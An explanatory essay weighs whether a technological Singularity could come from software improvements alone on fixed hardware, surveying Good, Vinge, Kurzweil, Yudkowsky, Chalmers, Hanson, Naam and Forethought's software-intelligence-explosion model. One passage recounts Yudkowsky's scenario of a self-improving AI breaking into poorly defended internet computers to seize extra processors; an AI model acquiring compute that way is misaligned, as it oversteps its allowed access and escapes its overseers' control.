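# Is the Singularity mainly a software problem? The argument that information can change arbitrarily fast

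## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, driven by machines smarter than people, advances too fast for people to follow or predict. Writers who expect it disagree about what would set the pace. Some think it depends on software alone, because the world already has vast numbers of computers and a program is only information, which can change as fast as anyone or anything can rewrite it. Others answer that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on things that take time to build or to happen, such as chip factories, power stations and laboratory experiments. The answer matters because runaway progress on existing computers could come with little warning, and because governments can count chips and restrict their export but can't control an idea for a better program in the same way.

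The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, adopted Good's argument and called the event "the Singularity". He meant the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and people's models of the future stop working. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the term more broadly in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), for a future period of technological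 change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life.

Good and Vinge start from machine intelligence, while Kurzweil's definition starts from technology as a whole, and one could happen without the other. Vinge recognized this. He noted that John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" decades earlier but seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, and without superhuman intelligence Vinge expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Kurzweil uses both senses. In a 2005 dialogue, *So what is the singularity?*, he explains the word by machine intelligence first matching human intelligence and then far surpassing it. An entry on the discussion site LessWrong credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with sorting the usages into three schools, one each for Good, Vinge and Kurzweil.

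Whether the Singularity is mainly a software problem can depend on how it is defined. If the AI systems in one data centre became far better than any person at mathematics and programming within a month, with no new chips, that would be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. Kurzweil's transformation of human life would still be some way off, because new medicines need trials and new factories have to be built. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its economic model of AI progress. It separates "narrow" capabilities, such as skill at improving AI programs, from "broad" ones that carry over to the rest of the economy, and allows that the narrow ones might advance rapidly without the broad ones.

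### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the case for software alone runs like this:

1. Software is information.
2. Information can change arbitrarily fast.
3. What a computer can do depends on its software.
4. Therefore machine intelligence can rise arbitrarily fast through changes in software alone.

Getting from there to the Singularity requires the further assumption that a fast enough rise in machine intelligence would make the rest of technology advance quickly too. The argument depends heavily on this assumption under Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity, but hardly needs it under Good's.

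Software is information, but the argument depends on what kind of change is meant. A computer can overwrite a program with random characters in an instant, and the result will be a broken program. The argument requires that information can *improve* arbitrarily fast, and to improve a program, someone or something must find the right change among a huge number of wrong ones. Whether that search can be arbitrarily fast is a separate question from how fast a disk can store the result.

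The conclusion also requires that a computer's abilities depend only on its software, not just that they depend partly on it. That is false, since no program will make a pocket calculator forecast the weather. A defender could argue instead that hardware does limit a computer's abilities, but that present software is so far below the limit that those abilities could increase enormously before anyone needs new hardware.

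That repaired version is the one worth examining. Call it the software-only claim: changes in software, on a fixed stock of hardware, are enough to produce the Singularity. It does not need the word "arbitrarily". A rise that took six months would outrun most people's ability to follow it, so a critic who proves that some physical speed limit exists has not yet touched the claim; the limit has to bite early enough to matter. An intelligence explosion that runs on better algorithms and data while the stock of chips stays the same goes by the name of a software intelligence explosion, and the software-only claim amounts to saying that one is possible and that it would go far enough. (Cunningham and colleagues keep "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which AI capabilities reach infinity in finite time. Good's looser sense is the more common one.)

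### Two meanings of "software problem"

People who call the Singularity "a software problem" may mean that new software is necessary, so that no amount of hardware would produce a Singularity without the right programs. Or they may mean that new software is sufficient, so that the right programs could produce one on existing computers.

Suppose a laboratory owns 1,000 chips and wants a machine that can do an engineer's job. If every known method fails on any number of chips, the laboratory needs new software. A researcher then finds a method that works but needs 5,000 chips. The new software alone is not enough, because the laboratory is 4,000 chips short. Now suppose a known method already works but needs 5,000 chips. A more efficient version that runs on 1,000 chips would be enough, but the laboratory does not need one, because it could buy 4,000 more chips instead.

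The software-only claim is that better software would be sufficient for a Singularity. Much of the support offered for it concerns whether better software is necessary, and the two are easy to confuse. Vinge thought the software would be hard to write but did not think it would be sufficient. He described four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, close links between people and computers, and improved human biology. He wrote that the first three depend in large part on better hardware, and he based his thirty-year forecast largely on the steady trend in hardware. He also expected the programming to be tricky, with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the human brain.

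At the time, it was unclear how far hardware still had to go. Vinge described a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. A minority there put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while most participants thought hardware would take ten to forty years to match the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day could have been up to ten billion times too weak. If they were right, Vinge thought, there might never be a Singularity.

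### What goes into an AI model

The line between software and hardware is less obvious in present-day AI than in an ordinary program. A model such as the ones behind ChatGPT is at its core a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers write a training program to set the weights rather than choosing them by hand. The weights start at random values, and the engineers feed in text. The network predicts the next fragment of a word, and the program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of fragments, the predictions are good. Developers usually then train the model on practice tasks, such as mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and strengthen whatever led to success.

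Researchers run experiments before they commit to a large training run. Someone might propose a different layout for the network or a different mixture of training text. Reading the code rarely shows whether the idea is good, so the researchers train small models with and without the change and compare them. Many ideas make no difference. Some help a small model but fail in a large one, which is expensive to discover.

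Once training ends, the model's weights are a file. The company loads the file onto its chips and runs many copies of the model at once, for customers or for its own research. Duplicating the file is quick and costs almost nothing, but each running copy uses memory, processing power and electricity for as long as it runs.

The training program, the data and the weights are all information, and the chips, the buildings and the power supply are not. Anyone who holds the weights file can alter a billion weights in seconds, but finding the values that make a model capable takes weeks or months of training on many thousands of chips. An engineer, or an AI doing the engineer's job, may need an afternoon to change the training program. Somebody then has to run the program to get a more capable model. Changing the program and producing new weights by training are both "changes in software", but the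 second is far slower.

### Compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

AI researchers use "compute" to mean the amount of calculation available or used, measured in arithmetic operations. Its three main kinds are training compute, which makes the final model; experiment compute, which tests research ideas; and inference compute, which runs finished models. A company with a fixed stock of chips can move them between these uses, but chip time used for experiments is not available for running copies of a model.

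An example gives a sense of the amounts. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion word fragments. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each fragment, which makes

6 × (100 billion) × (10 trillion) = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips need about 17 days.

Now a researcher finds a training method that produces an equally able model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a given level of ability requires. The new method halves that requirement, so algorithmic efficiency doubles. The laboratory could stop after less than nine days, but it will more likely use the full 17 days to get a better model, one that would have taken 12 × 10²⁴ operations by the old method. This 12 × 10²⁴ is the laboratory's effective compute,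 which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, with the old method's efficiency set to 1. If the laboratory also triples its chips for the same 17 days, its training compute rises to 18 × 10²⁴ operations and its effective compute to 36 × 10²⁴, six times the original amount.

A sixfold gain could equally have come from a sixfold improvement in method on the original 10,000 chips, or from 60,000 chips and no new ideas. The software-only claim looks reasonable at first because the two factors are interchangeable in this calculation. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency can keep rising quickly, and by a large amount, while the number of chips stays the same.

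Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, measured by the computation needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. That is between nine and ten doublings, or one about every nine months. GPT-2 is a modest target by now, and they warn that a fuller account would have to consider what models can do in practice and whether the gains depend on the scale of training. The measure also excludes the computation used in the experiments behind the better methods, so a 700-fold gain does not prove that software improved independently of hardware.

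Cunningham and colleagues include those experiments in their model of the whole process, which is a loop. More efficient algorithms, together with training compute and data, yield more capable AI. More capable AI, together with human researchers, experiment compute and inference compute, yields more efficient algorithms. Compute therefore enters the loop at three points. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth that keeps speeding up without any added outside input, such as chips or human researchers.

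### Why the question is live in 2026

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The same month Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, wrote on the social network X, "We are in the Singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) quote both remarks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a weaker claim in May, when he told the audience at a Google conference, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." He told Albergotti (2026) in an interview that he and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand. In a conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) introduced and published, he again spoke of foothills and added that people would probably recognise them as foothills only ten years later.

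These remarks are weak evidence that the Singularity has begun. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that nobody even knows what the word means. He has a point, because Altman thinks of a gradual change during which daily life goes on much as before, so almost any new capability could count as a sign of it. Musk's record of predictions is also poor. In 2024, according to Electrek (2026), he predicted artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at every kind of task) by 2025, and he moved the date to 2026 when 2025 had passed.

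The more telling disagreement is about how much of its own development AI now carries out. Experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answered no, arguing that AI cannot yet make itself smarter. Their answer is too categorical, because AI already contributes to its own development. According to Axios, Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, said the same summer that Claude was already helping to build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Axios added that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the enormous computing infrastructure that training requires.

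When Musk announced in January 2026 that "we have entered the technological singularity", he attributed AI's exponential growth to better chips and data as well as better algorithms, LaPresse (2026) reported. A few weeks later, in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, he called the moment "the very early stages of the singularity" and observed that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power.

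## The case that software alone is enough

People often repeat the argument that software is information and can therefore change at any speed, but it has no obvious author, and published writers tend not to go as far as its conclusion. The essay *Software, the boundless machine* (2020) contains the first premise almost word for word: "Software is simply information about how to solve problems". It also describes software as free of limits in space and time, but only in the sense that an algorithm can be correct for any amount of memory and that a program doesn't rust. Neither point shows how quickly anyone can improve a program.

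The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had criticized the outlook behind the argument much earlier, in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). His more excited colleagues, he wrote, believed that life and the physical universe would soon become "mercurial", as software supposedly is. Some of them thought that a computer system needs only one layer capable of fast change. They imagined that a neural network running on an old operating system might grow until it had a moment of insight and rewrote that operating system. Lanier objected that the slow layers usually determine what a system can become. His colleagues were also counting on better hardware, because they expected the network to become big enough through Moore's law, the long-running trend for transistors on a chip to double in number about every two years.

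Keith Curtis, a former Microsoft programmer, came closer to the software-only claim. In *Software and the Singularity* (2010) he wrote that the benefits of the Singularity would arrive as soon as software became "smart", and that "we don't need to wait for any further Moore's law progress". He reasoned that a one-gigahertz processor can perform a thousand operations a second on each of a million pieces of data, which he took to be enough to interpret a photograph. His estimate covers running a finished vision program, but not the computation needed to find one. When Curtis made his case to Kurzweil in an open letter later that year, Kurzweil agreed that software would ultimately provide everything people need, but only once desktop "nanofactories" could turn it into physical products.

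### What a program can do that a person or a factory can't

The stronger case rests on particular advantages of software, and the most important is that it can be copied. Each good scientist takes decades to raise and train. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, pointed out that a very intelligent machine would be expensive to train but that its successor would cost very little, because the contents of the first machine's memory can be transferred to it. Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, imagined an AI becoming a world expert in some field and its owners then cloning it to get "an instant community of collaborating experts".

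A laboratory could run enough copies of its model to match a large workforce. The one in the earlier example has 10,000 chips and a model of 100 billion weights. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each word fragment, or 2 × 10¹¹ operations a fragment. The chips that trained the model perform a combined 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough to produce 20 million fragments a second. If a person's thinking amounts to ten fragments a second, this would match the output of two million people. Chips usually work less efficiently when running a model than when training one, but even a tenth of that output would equal 200,000 people working without sleep. The copies would be only as good as the model, would share its blind spots, and would leave no chips free for experiments.

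Software is also easy to edit. Improving a program only requires changing a file, whereas a better chip has to be designed, manufactured and installed. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count nearly everything except the machines as software: the layout of the network, the training method, the data, and the "scaffolding", meaning the code around a model that lets it use tools or divide a task among several copies. Some of these changes don't require retraining a large model. They cite an analysis in which single techniques applied after the main training run often improved performance on particular kinds of task by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally by as much as about a hundredfold increase would. This is probably the best evidence that editing alone can achieve a lot.

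Good expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times as fast as the brain does, although he thought an ultraintelligent machine would also have to be "ultraparallel", doing many things at once. Loosemore and Goertzel note that neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond, and they consider a thousandfold electronic speedup a conservative guess. But this speed advantage comes from the chips, not the program. On a fixed stock of hardware, a developer can make an AI think faster only by reducing the computation each thought requires or by running fewer copies. Vinge mentioned the reverse trade, in which a program equal to a human mind might run on hardware weaker than a brain if people accepted a very slow thinker, but he called this possibility far-fetched.

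Improvements to software also spread quickly. When a developer improves a model, the new file can replace the old one on every machine within hours, whereas surgeons have to read about a better technique and practise it. Solomonoff saw a similar advantage within a single large machine, because its parts can have access to everything in one another, while two scientists have to communicate through speech and writing. He therefore expected an *n*-fold increase in a machine's capacity to raise its scientific output by much more than *n* times.

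All of these would help a company with human researchers. An intelligence explosion also requires the program to work on its own design, which people can't do with their brains.

### Self-improvement from Good to Chalmers

Good did not say whether his ultraintelligent machine would design better machines by improving the circuits or the programs. Solomonoff separated the two. He laid out a series of milestones and considered the most critical bottleneck to be a general theory of problem solving, which is a software problem. He thought it could take anywhere from one to fifty years. A later milestone was a machine that could usefully work on improving itself. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had already failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, though successful in several other areas, could not devise good rules of thumb for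 itself.

Once machines matched human computer scientists, Solomonoff expected growth to run away, and he wrote down two equations for it:

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on AI, measured as the share of the original community's capacity that it would buy at the starting price. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that a community of size 1 doubles x every four years. More machine scientists make computing cheaper, so the same spending then adds even more of them. If R is 0.1, c reaches infinity in about 11 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down before that point, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely in the same period.

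Each turn of this loop depends on cheaper hardware. Anders Sandberg, who studied the future of technology at Oxford, therefore listed Solomonoff in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) among the people who use a "hardware argument" for the Singularity. Yudkowsky also began with a hardware argument. In a 1996 essay, he supposed that computing speed doubles every two years, as experienced by the researchers doing the work. If those researchers are AIs running on the computers they improve, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

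In his later work, Yudkowsky located the loop in the AI's own code. He coined the term "seed AI", which the LessWrong entry *Seed AI* defines as a general AI that improves itself by rewriting its own source code without human help. Such an AI might start with little intelligence and pass the human level after many rounds of rewriting. Yudkowsky contrasted this with human progress, in which science has produced better methods and instruments for doing science, but the brains that use them are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago.

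In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, came close to the software-only claim. They suspected that "AI is primarily a software problem that will require new insight", and gave two reasons to expect rapid improvement once that insight came. First, humans are the first species able to build a technological civilization and may be the least intelligent that could, so much greater intelligence should be possible. Second, hardware might by then be so plentiful that developers could run many fast copies of an AI at once, a situation now known as a hardware overhang. They admitted that an AI would make the easiest improvements first and could then face diminishing returns. Their claim about software concerns what is scarce before powerful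 AI exists, and much of their case for rapid improvement afterwards depends on abundant hardware.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sets out the whole argument in numbered premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI+ would follow soon after AI if people reach AI by an "extendible" method, one that is easy to improve. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer.

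The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the newest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers also considers how the thesis could fail, with gains of 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. In that case intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point, even if each generation takes a microsecond. So even if software could change arbitrarily fast, that alone would not produce an intelligence explosion, which also depends on the size of the successive improvements.

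Chalmers's argument requires only a narrower ability that amplifies itself, not a single quantity called intelligence. His example is programming, since a better programmer can write a program that is better still at programming. Other abilities would improve only to the extent that they correlate with the self-amplifying one, and he regards that correlation as an open question for each ability.

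When he writes that "the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI is software, not hardware", he means the path up to human-level AI, where the right algorithms are missing. His argument that the later steps would come quickly also assumes that the machines would run on hardware much faster than the brain, so it doesn't support the software-only claim.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on tools, insight and hardware

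The economist Robin Hanson had challenged Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, which was later published as a book. Hanson began by noting that some tools help to improve other tools, and that sometimes the tools in a set improve one another. He observed that these "favorable storms of mutual improvement" usually run out quickly. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that wants money to improve its own tools in private until they are good enough to take over the world. Most investors would turn it down, and Hanson asked why a self-improving AI project deserved more belief.

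Yudkowsky replied that ordinary tools provide only weak feedback. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one of his posts in the exchange, a man hears about compound interest and buys a single bond that pays $500 a year. He thinks he has understood, but he spends the $500, so his total earnings keep rising in a straight line. They would grow exponentially only if he kept reinvesting them. A computer on an engineer's desk is like the single bond, because it helps the engineer without changing the engineer's brain. An AI that improves the part of itself that makes improvements is like an investor who reinvests, because each improvement increases its ability to make more.

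Yudkowsky thought insight into how minds work mattered most, but that hardware mattered too. In one of his scenarios, an AI running on a thousand processors is improving so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet and uses the extra processors to improve much faster. The AI now has far more hardware, although the world's total has not changed. Whether this counts as an explosion from software alone depends on whether the hardware held fixed is the world's or the AI's.

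Hanson doubted that a few insights into the architecture of a mind could matter so much. He thought that a capable mind consists mostly of accumulated knowledge, and that progress comes in small pieces from many places that borrow from one another, so a lone project with a clever design would still lack most of the pieces. He also took more seriously a different route to human-level machines, copying human brains in detail into computers, which has to wait for cheap computing as well as good scanners. He and Yudkowsky never settled the matter. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recast his side as a question about the returns on reinvested thought, and counted additional computing power, alongside better algorithms, as something an AI could invest in.

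### Seven possible limits

Sandberg asked members of an email list which factor would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself, and offered seven candidates. Loosemore and Goertzel, both AI researchers, answered all seven.

| Sandberg's possible limit | Answer from Loosemore and Goertzel |
|---|---|
| Economic growth rate | Competition between countries would make AI projects drive growth, whatever the rate had been before |
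| Availability of investment | Governments and companies would pour money into a working system |
| Gathering of empirical information | Cleverer researchers would find quicker experiments |
| Software complexity | The AI could program with better tools than people have, or build faster hardware |
| Hardware demands | If the first system needs a supercomputer, only the early stages are slow |
| Bandwidth | Much of the research splits into parts that need little communication |
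| Lightspeed lags | Neurons are so slow that a large speedup is possible before these lags matter |

They make the task easier in two ways. They date the start of the explosion from when an AI that understands its own design "turns up for work" at an AI laboratory, which leaves out the difficulty of building that AI. They also ask only for a limited explosion, from human level to between a hundred and a thousand times human level, and say that even a climb lasting a century would be "an explosion of sorts". Limiting the size is reasonable, since a Singularity doesn't require infinite intelligence. But a century-long climb would give people plenty of time to follow what was happening.

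Loosemore and Goertzel argue for an intelligence explosion, but they don't claim that software alone would be enough. If the AI finds its own code too hard to improve, they say, it "could always leave the software alone and develop faster hardware", and they think faster hardware is probably the quickest way for an AI to become more intelligent. Even their example of a sudden explosion, in which the first AI doubles its intelligence in two months, involves additional hardware as well as a modest number of software changes. New hardware would also take time, because an AI that designs new chips has to wait for somebody to make them.

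### Faster and faster on fixed chips

Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, deliberately remove that fallback. They begin with a simple model in which AI progress comes from more hardware and better software, and human researchers work on both. Then they hold the stock of chips fixed and replace the researchers with AI systems that can do the job of any remote research worker at a leading AI company. These systems improve the software, which makes them better at improving it further.

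Nothing in this version happens arbitrarily fast. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles after six months, then after five more, then four, three, two and one. Those six doublings make a 64-fold gain in 21 months, and each takes at least a month. The claim is only that the intervals shrink for long enough to matter. Eth and Davidson think the first systems able to automate all AI research might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months. That is much slower than the "hard takeoff" Vinge (2005) described in conference slides, which might take less than 100 hours.

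Better AI speeds up research, but the remaining discoveries get harder because the easier ones are made first. The intervals shrink only if the first effect is stronger. Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has been improving with how fast the number of researchers has been growing, and conclude that it probably is. They estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, midway between about eight months for training and about four months based on the cost of running models. They acknowledge that the second figure also reflects falling hardware prices and changes in profit margins.

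They also consider two physical obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models could take months. They reply that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for experiments and training runs, so both finish sooner on the same chips. If algorithmic efficiency rose eightfold, the 17-day training run from the earlier example would take about two days, and the laboratory could go through many more generations in a year. This is a good but partial answer, because the laboratory can't use the same gain both to shorten a run and to train a better model. An explosion needs both, so efficiency has to rise fast enough to allow shorter runs and better models at the same time.

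Eth and Davidson add that they hold hardware constant only for the sake of analysis. Companies would keep buying chips, which makes an intelligence explosion more likely than their software argument suggests. They also cite contrary evidence from a survey of algorithms of all kinds, most of them unrelated to AI. Over several decades, about a quarter of the algorithm families doubled in efficiency more than once a year when applied to very large problems, while close to half barely improved, even though all of them were information that anyone could have edited at any time.

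## The case that software is the scarce and slow ingredient

Some writers agree that software is the main problem but conclude that progress will be slow, because good software is hard to make. Lanier thought software was subject to "a reverse Moore's Law", in which programs became slower and more bloated as processors got faster and memory got cheaper, until they had used up the gain. His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching, which took about an hour around 1990 and all night ten years later on a far faster laptop.

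Part of Lanier's explanation was mathematical. For many programs, a problem twice as large takes much more than twice as long. For example, if a program compares every file with every other file, ten times as many files require about a hundred times as many comparisons. Hardware also improves unevenly, and in Lanier's laptop the disk's capacity had grown faster than the speed of its connection. The rest was about how people write programs. Ordinary software "breaks before it bends", so a small mistake can stop all of it. Large programs also fill up with old code that new code has to work with, and programmers in a hurry rarely make things easier for later programmers. Lanier asked whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or because of its own nature. He had only "metaphorical support" for the second answer, but he thought no question about humanity's future was more important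 if there was anything in the predictions of Kurzweil and others like him.

Lanier's evidence came from programs that people write line by line, and present-day AI depends much less on those. A neural network with billions of weights is less brittle, because it usually works about as well after a small change to one of them. Lanier also admitted that speech recognition and translation had improved, and both later relied on neural networks. But the code that trains a network is still ordinary code and can break like any other program.

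Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves expected slow progress for a different reason. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they argued that writing the software for a Singularity would first require a deep understanding of human cognition, which a "complexity brake" would slow. The further scientists get in understanding a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Breakthroughs also come irregularly, so Allen and Greaves saw no reason to expect the smooth exponential progress that Kurzweil's date of 2045 required.

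The research group AI Impacts sets out Allen's argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. Allen considers three routes to the software and finds each too slow: understanding the brain, duplicating a brain, and building something equivalent from scratch. Even a good scan of a brain, for example, would be of little use to someone who didn't know how its parts behave. AI Impacts objects that Allen did not measure how fast brain science or AI was progressing, or how far each had to go, so his argument could not rule out a particular date.

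In *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011), Kurzweil replied that Allen didn't seem to have read his book, written partly to answer the criticism that software is "stuck in the mud". He argued that the genome contains the brain's design and, once compressed, holds less information than many existing programs. He also cited a production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors made the solution about 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms made it about 43,000 times faster. So software can improve much faster than hardware, at least on a well-defined problem that many mathematicians have worked on. Neither argument shows how long it takes to discover the software for a mind.

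Allen and Greaves were wrong that a deep theory of cognition must come first. Developers without such a theory have built models that write most of a company's code, because training finds weights that nobody knows how to write by hand. A complexity brake could still slow the search for better training methods.

### Naam's ceiling

Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer who had worked at Microsoft, was more interested in what would happen after the first human-level AI. *Is it time to give up on the singularity?*, a Gizmodo article, quotes him as saying he was sure machines could in principle become smarter than people, but he thought this was "tremendously harder and further away" than the keenest enthusiasts believed. He explained why in two 2014 blog posts, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam wrote that a dollar buys trillions of times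 more computing power than in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, the work grows with the square of the size of the problem. He suspected that designing a mind is similar.

Suppose the effort needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and that a human team with an intelligence of 1 can just manage to build a machine with an intelligence of 2. That machine can put in twice the team's effort in the same time. Twice the effort buys only √2, or about 1.41, times the intelligence, so its successor reaches 2.83. The next machines reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series never passes 4. (In his first post Naam gave a gloomier figure, a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as its designer. That can't be right on his own assumptions, since the less intelligent human team had already built something better.)

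The ceiling also depends on each machine starting from nothing and having the same amount of time. If each one instead builds on what the last one learned, going from intelligence 2 to 3 takes 9 − 4 = 5 units of effort, and going from 10 to 11 takes 121 − 100 = 21. The effort needed for the next step then grows roughly in line with the intelligence available, and progress continues at a steady pace rather than exploding. With a gentler rule than the square, it could explode, so the answer depends on an exponent that Naam took from chemistry rather than from any measurement of AI research. The novelist William Hertling, in *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), compared the whole question to the Drake equation for extraterrestrial life, a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), considers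 the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis poorly supported too.

Gwern doubts that we can learn much about intelligence from theorems about computational difficulty. Many of these theorems concern exact answers in the worst case, while people and machines usually need only good approximations. Finding the shortest route through many cities can be extremely hard, but by 2007 researchers had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. Gwern also objects that Naam assumes the AI's resources are fixed, when a capable AI could obtain more computers. That's a fair reply to Naam, but it doesn't support the software-only claim, which also assumes fixed hardware.

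### Why a late arrival could be a sudden one

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) concludes that if software is slow to develop, people may have little time to prepare. The paper begins with an argument, which it attributes to Solomonoff, Vinge and others, that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060, because computers more powerful than the brain will be cheap within a few decades and the software will follow within about two more.

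The second step is the doubtful one. In his account of the argument, Sandberg noted that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suspected that progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't achieve as much as 1,000 people working for ten.

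Hardware keeps getting cheaper while the software is being developed. If the software comes early, the first human-level AI will probably need about as much computing power as its developers can afford, and any intelligence explosion will have to wait for more hardware. If the software comes late, the developers will be able to afford far more computing power than the AI needs, a situation that Yudkowsky, Salamon and their colleagues described as a hardware overhang.

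An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose a company finishes a program equal to a good engineer, and $10 million buys enough chips to run 100 copies. If the company instead finishes the same program ten years later, and the price of computing halves every two years, the price will have halved five times. The same $10 million will then buy 2⁵ = 32 times as much computing, enough to run 3,200 copies.

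Sandberg therefore thought that people pessimistic about software should expect a late but very sharp Singularity, and that it was hard to argue coherently for a late and smooth one. He worried that most societies would be unprepared for a sudden breakthrough after decades of disappointment. One remedy would be to slow Moore's law, but he doubted anyone would want to.

Whatever delayed the software may still slow progress after it arrives. If 10,000 people can't do in one year what 1,000 can do in ten, then 3,200 copies may not achieve much more than 100 copies would. *Parallelization constraints*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that useful effort in automated research generally depends on whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers or the means of dividing and combining their work. Faster copies would help more than extra ones, but an AI that thinks a hundred times faster still has to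 wait for the results of its experiments.

### How much spare hardware is there?

Developers train their best AI models on the largest clusters of chips they can get, which looks more like Sandberg's early scenario. They did not finish a program and then find the hardware for it already available, as the late scenario assumes.

AI developers still have some room to expand their compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, weighted by their power, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. If OpenAI had taken over all the other chips, it would have had seven to ten times as much compute, well short of the factor of 32 in the example. Most of those chips were already being used to recommend videos, generate images and run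 rival models. Epoch AI also calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years.

A large overhang can still exist, because running a model takes far less compute than training it. In the earlier example, the compute used for the 17-day training run could run one copy of the model at a person's pace for about 95,000 years, which is why the same chips could match such a large workforce once training was over. Sandberg expected an early AI to leave little computing power for extra copies, but he was probably wrong about AI that needs this much training.

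Estimates for real companies are also large. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimated about 7 million, by comparing how much text OpenAI's models could process with how much a person processes in a working day. This covers only tasks the models could already do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed. That projection assumes large gains in algorithmic efficiency before then.

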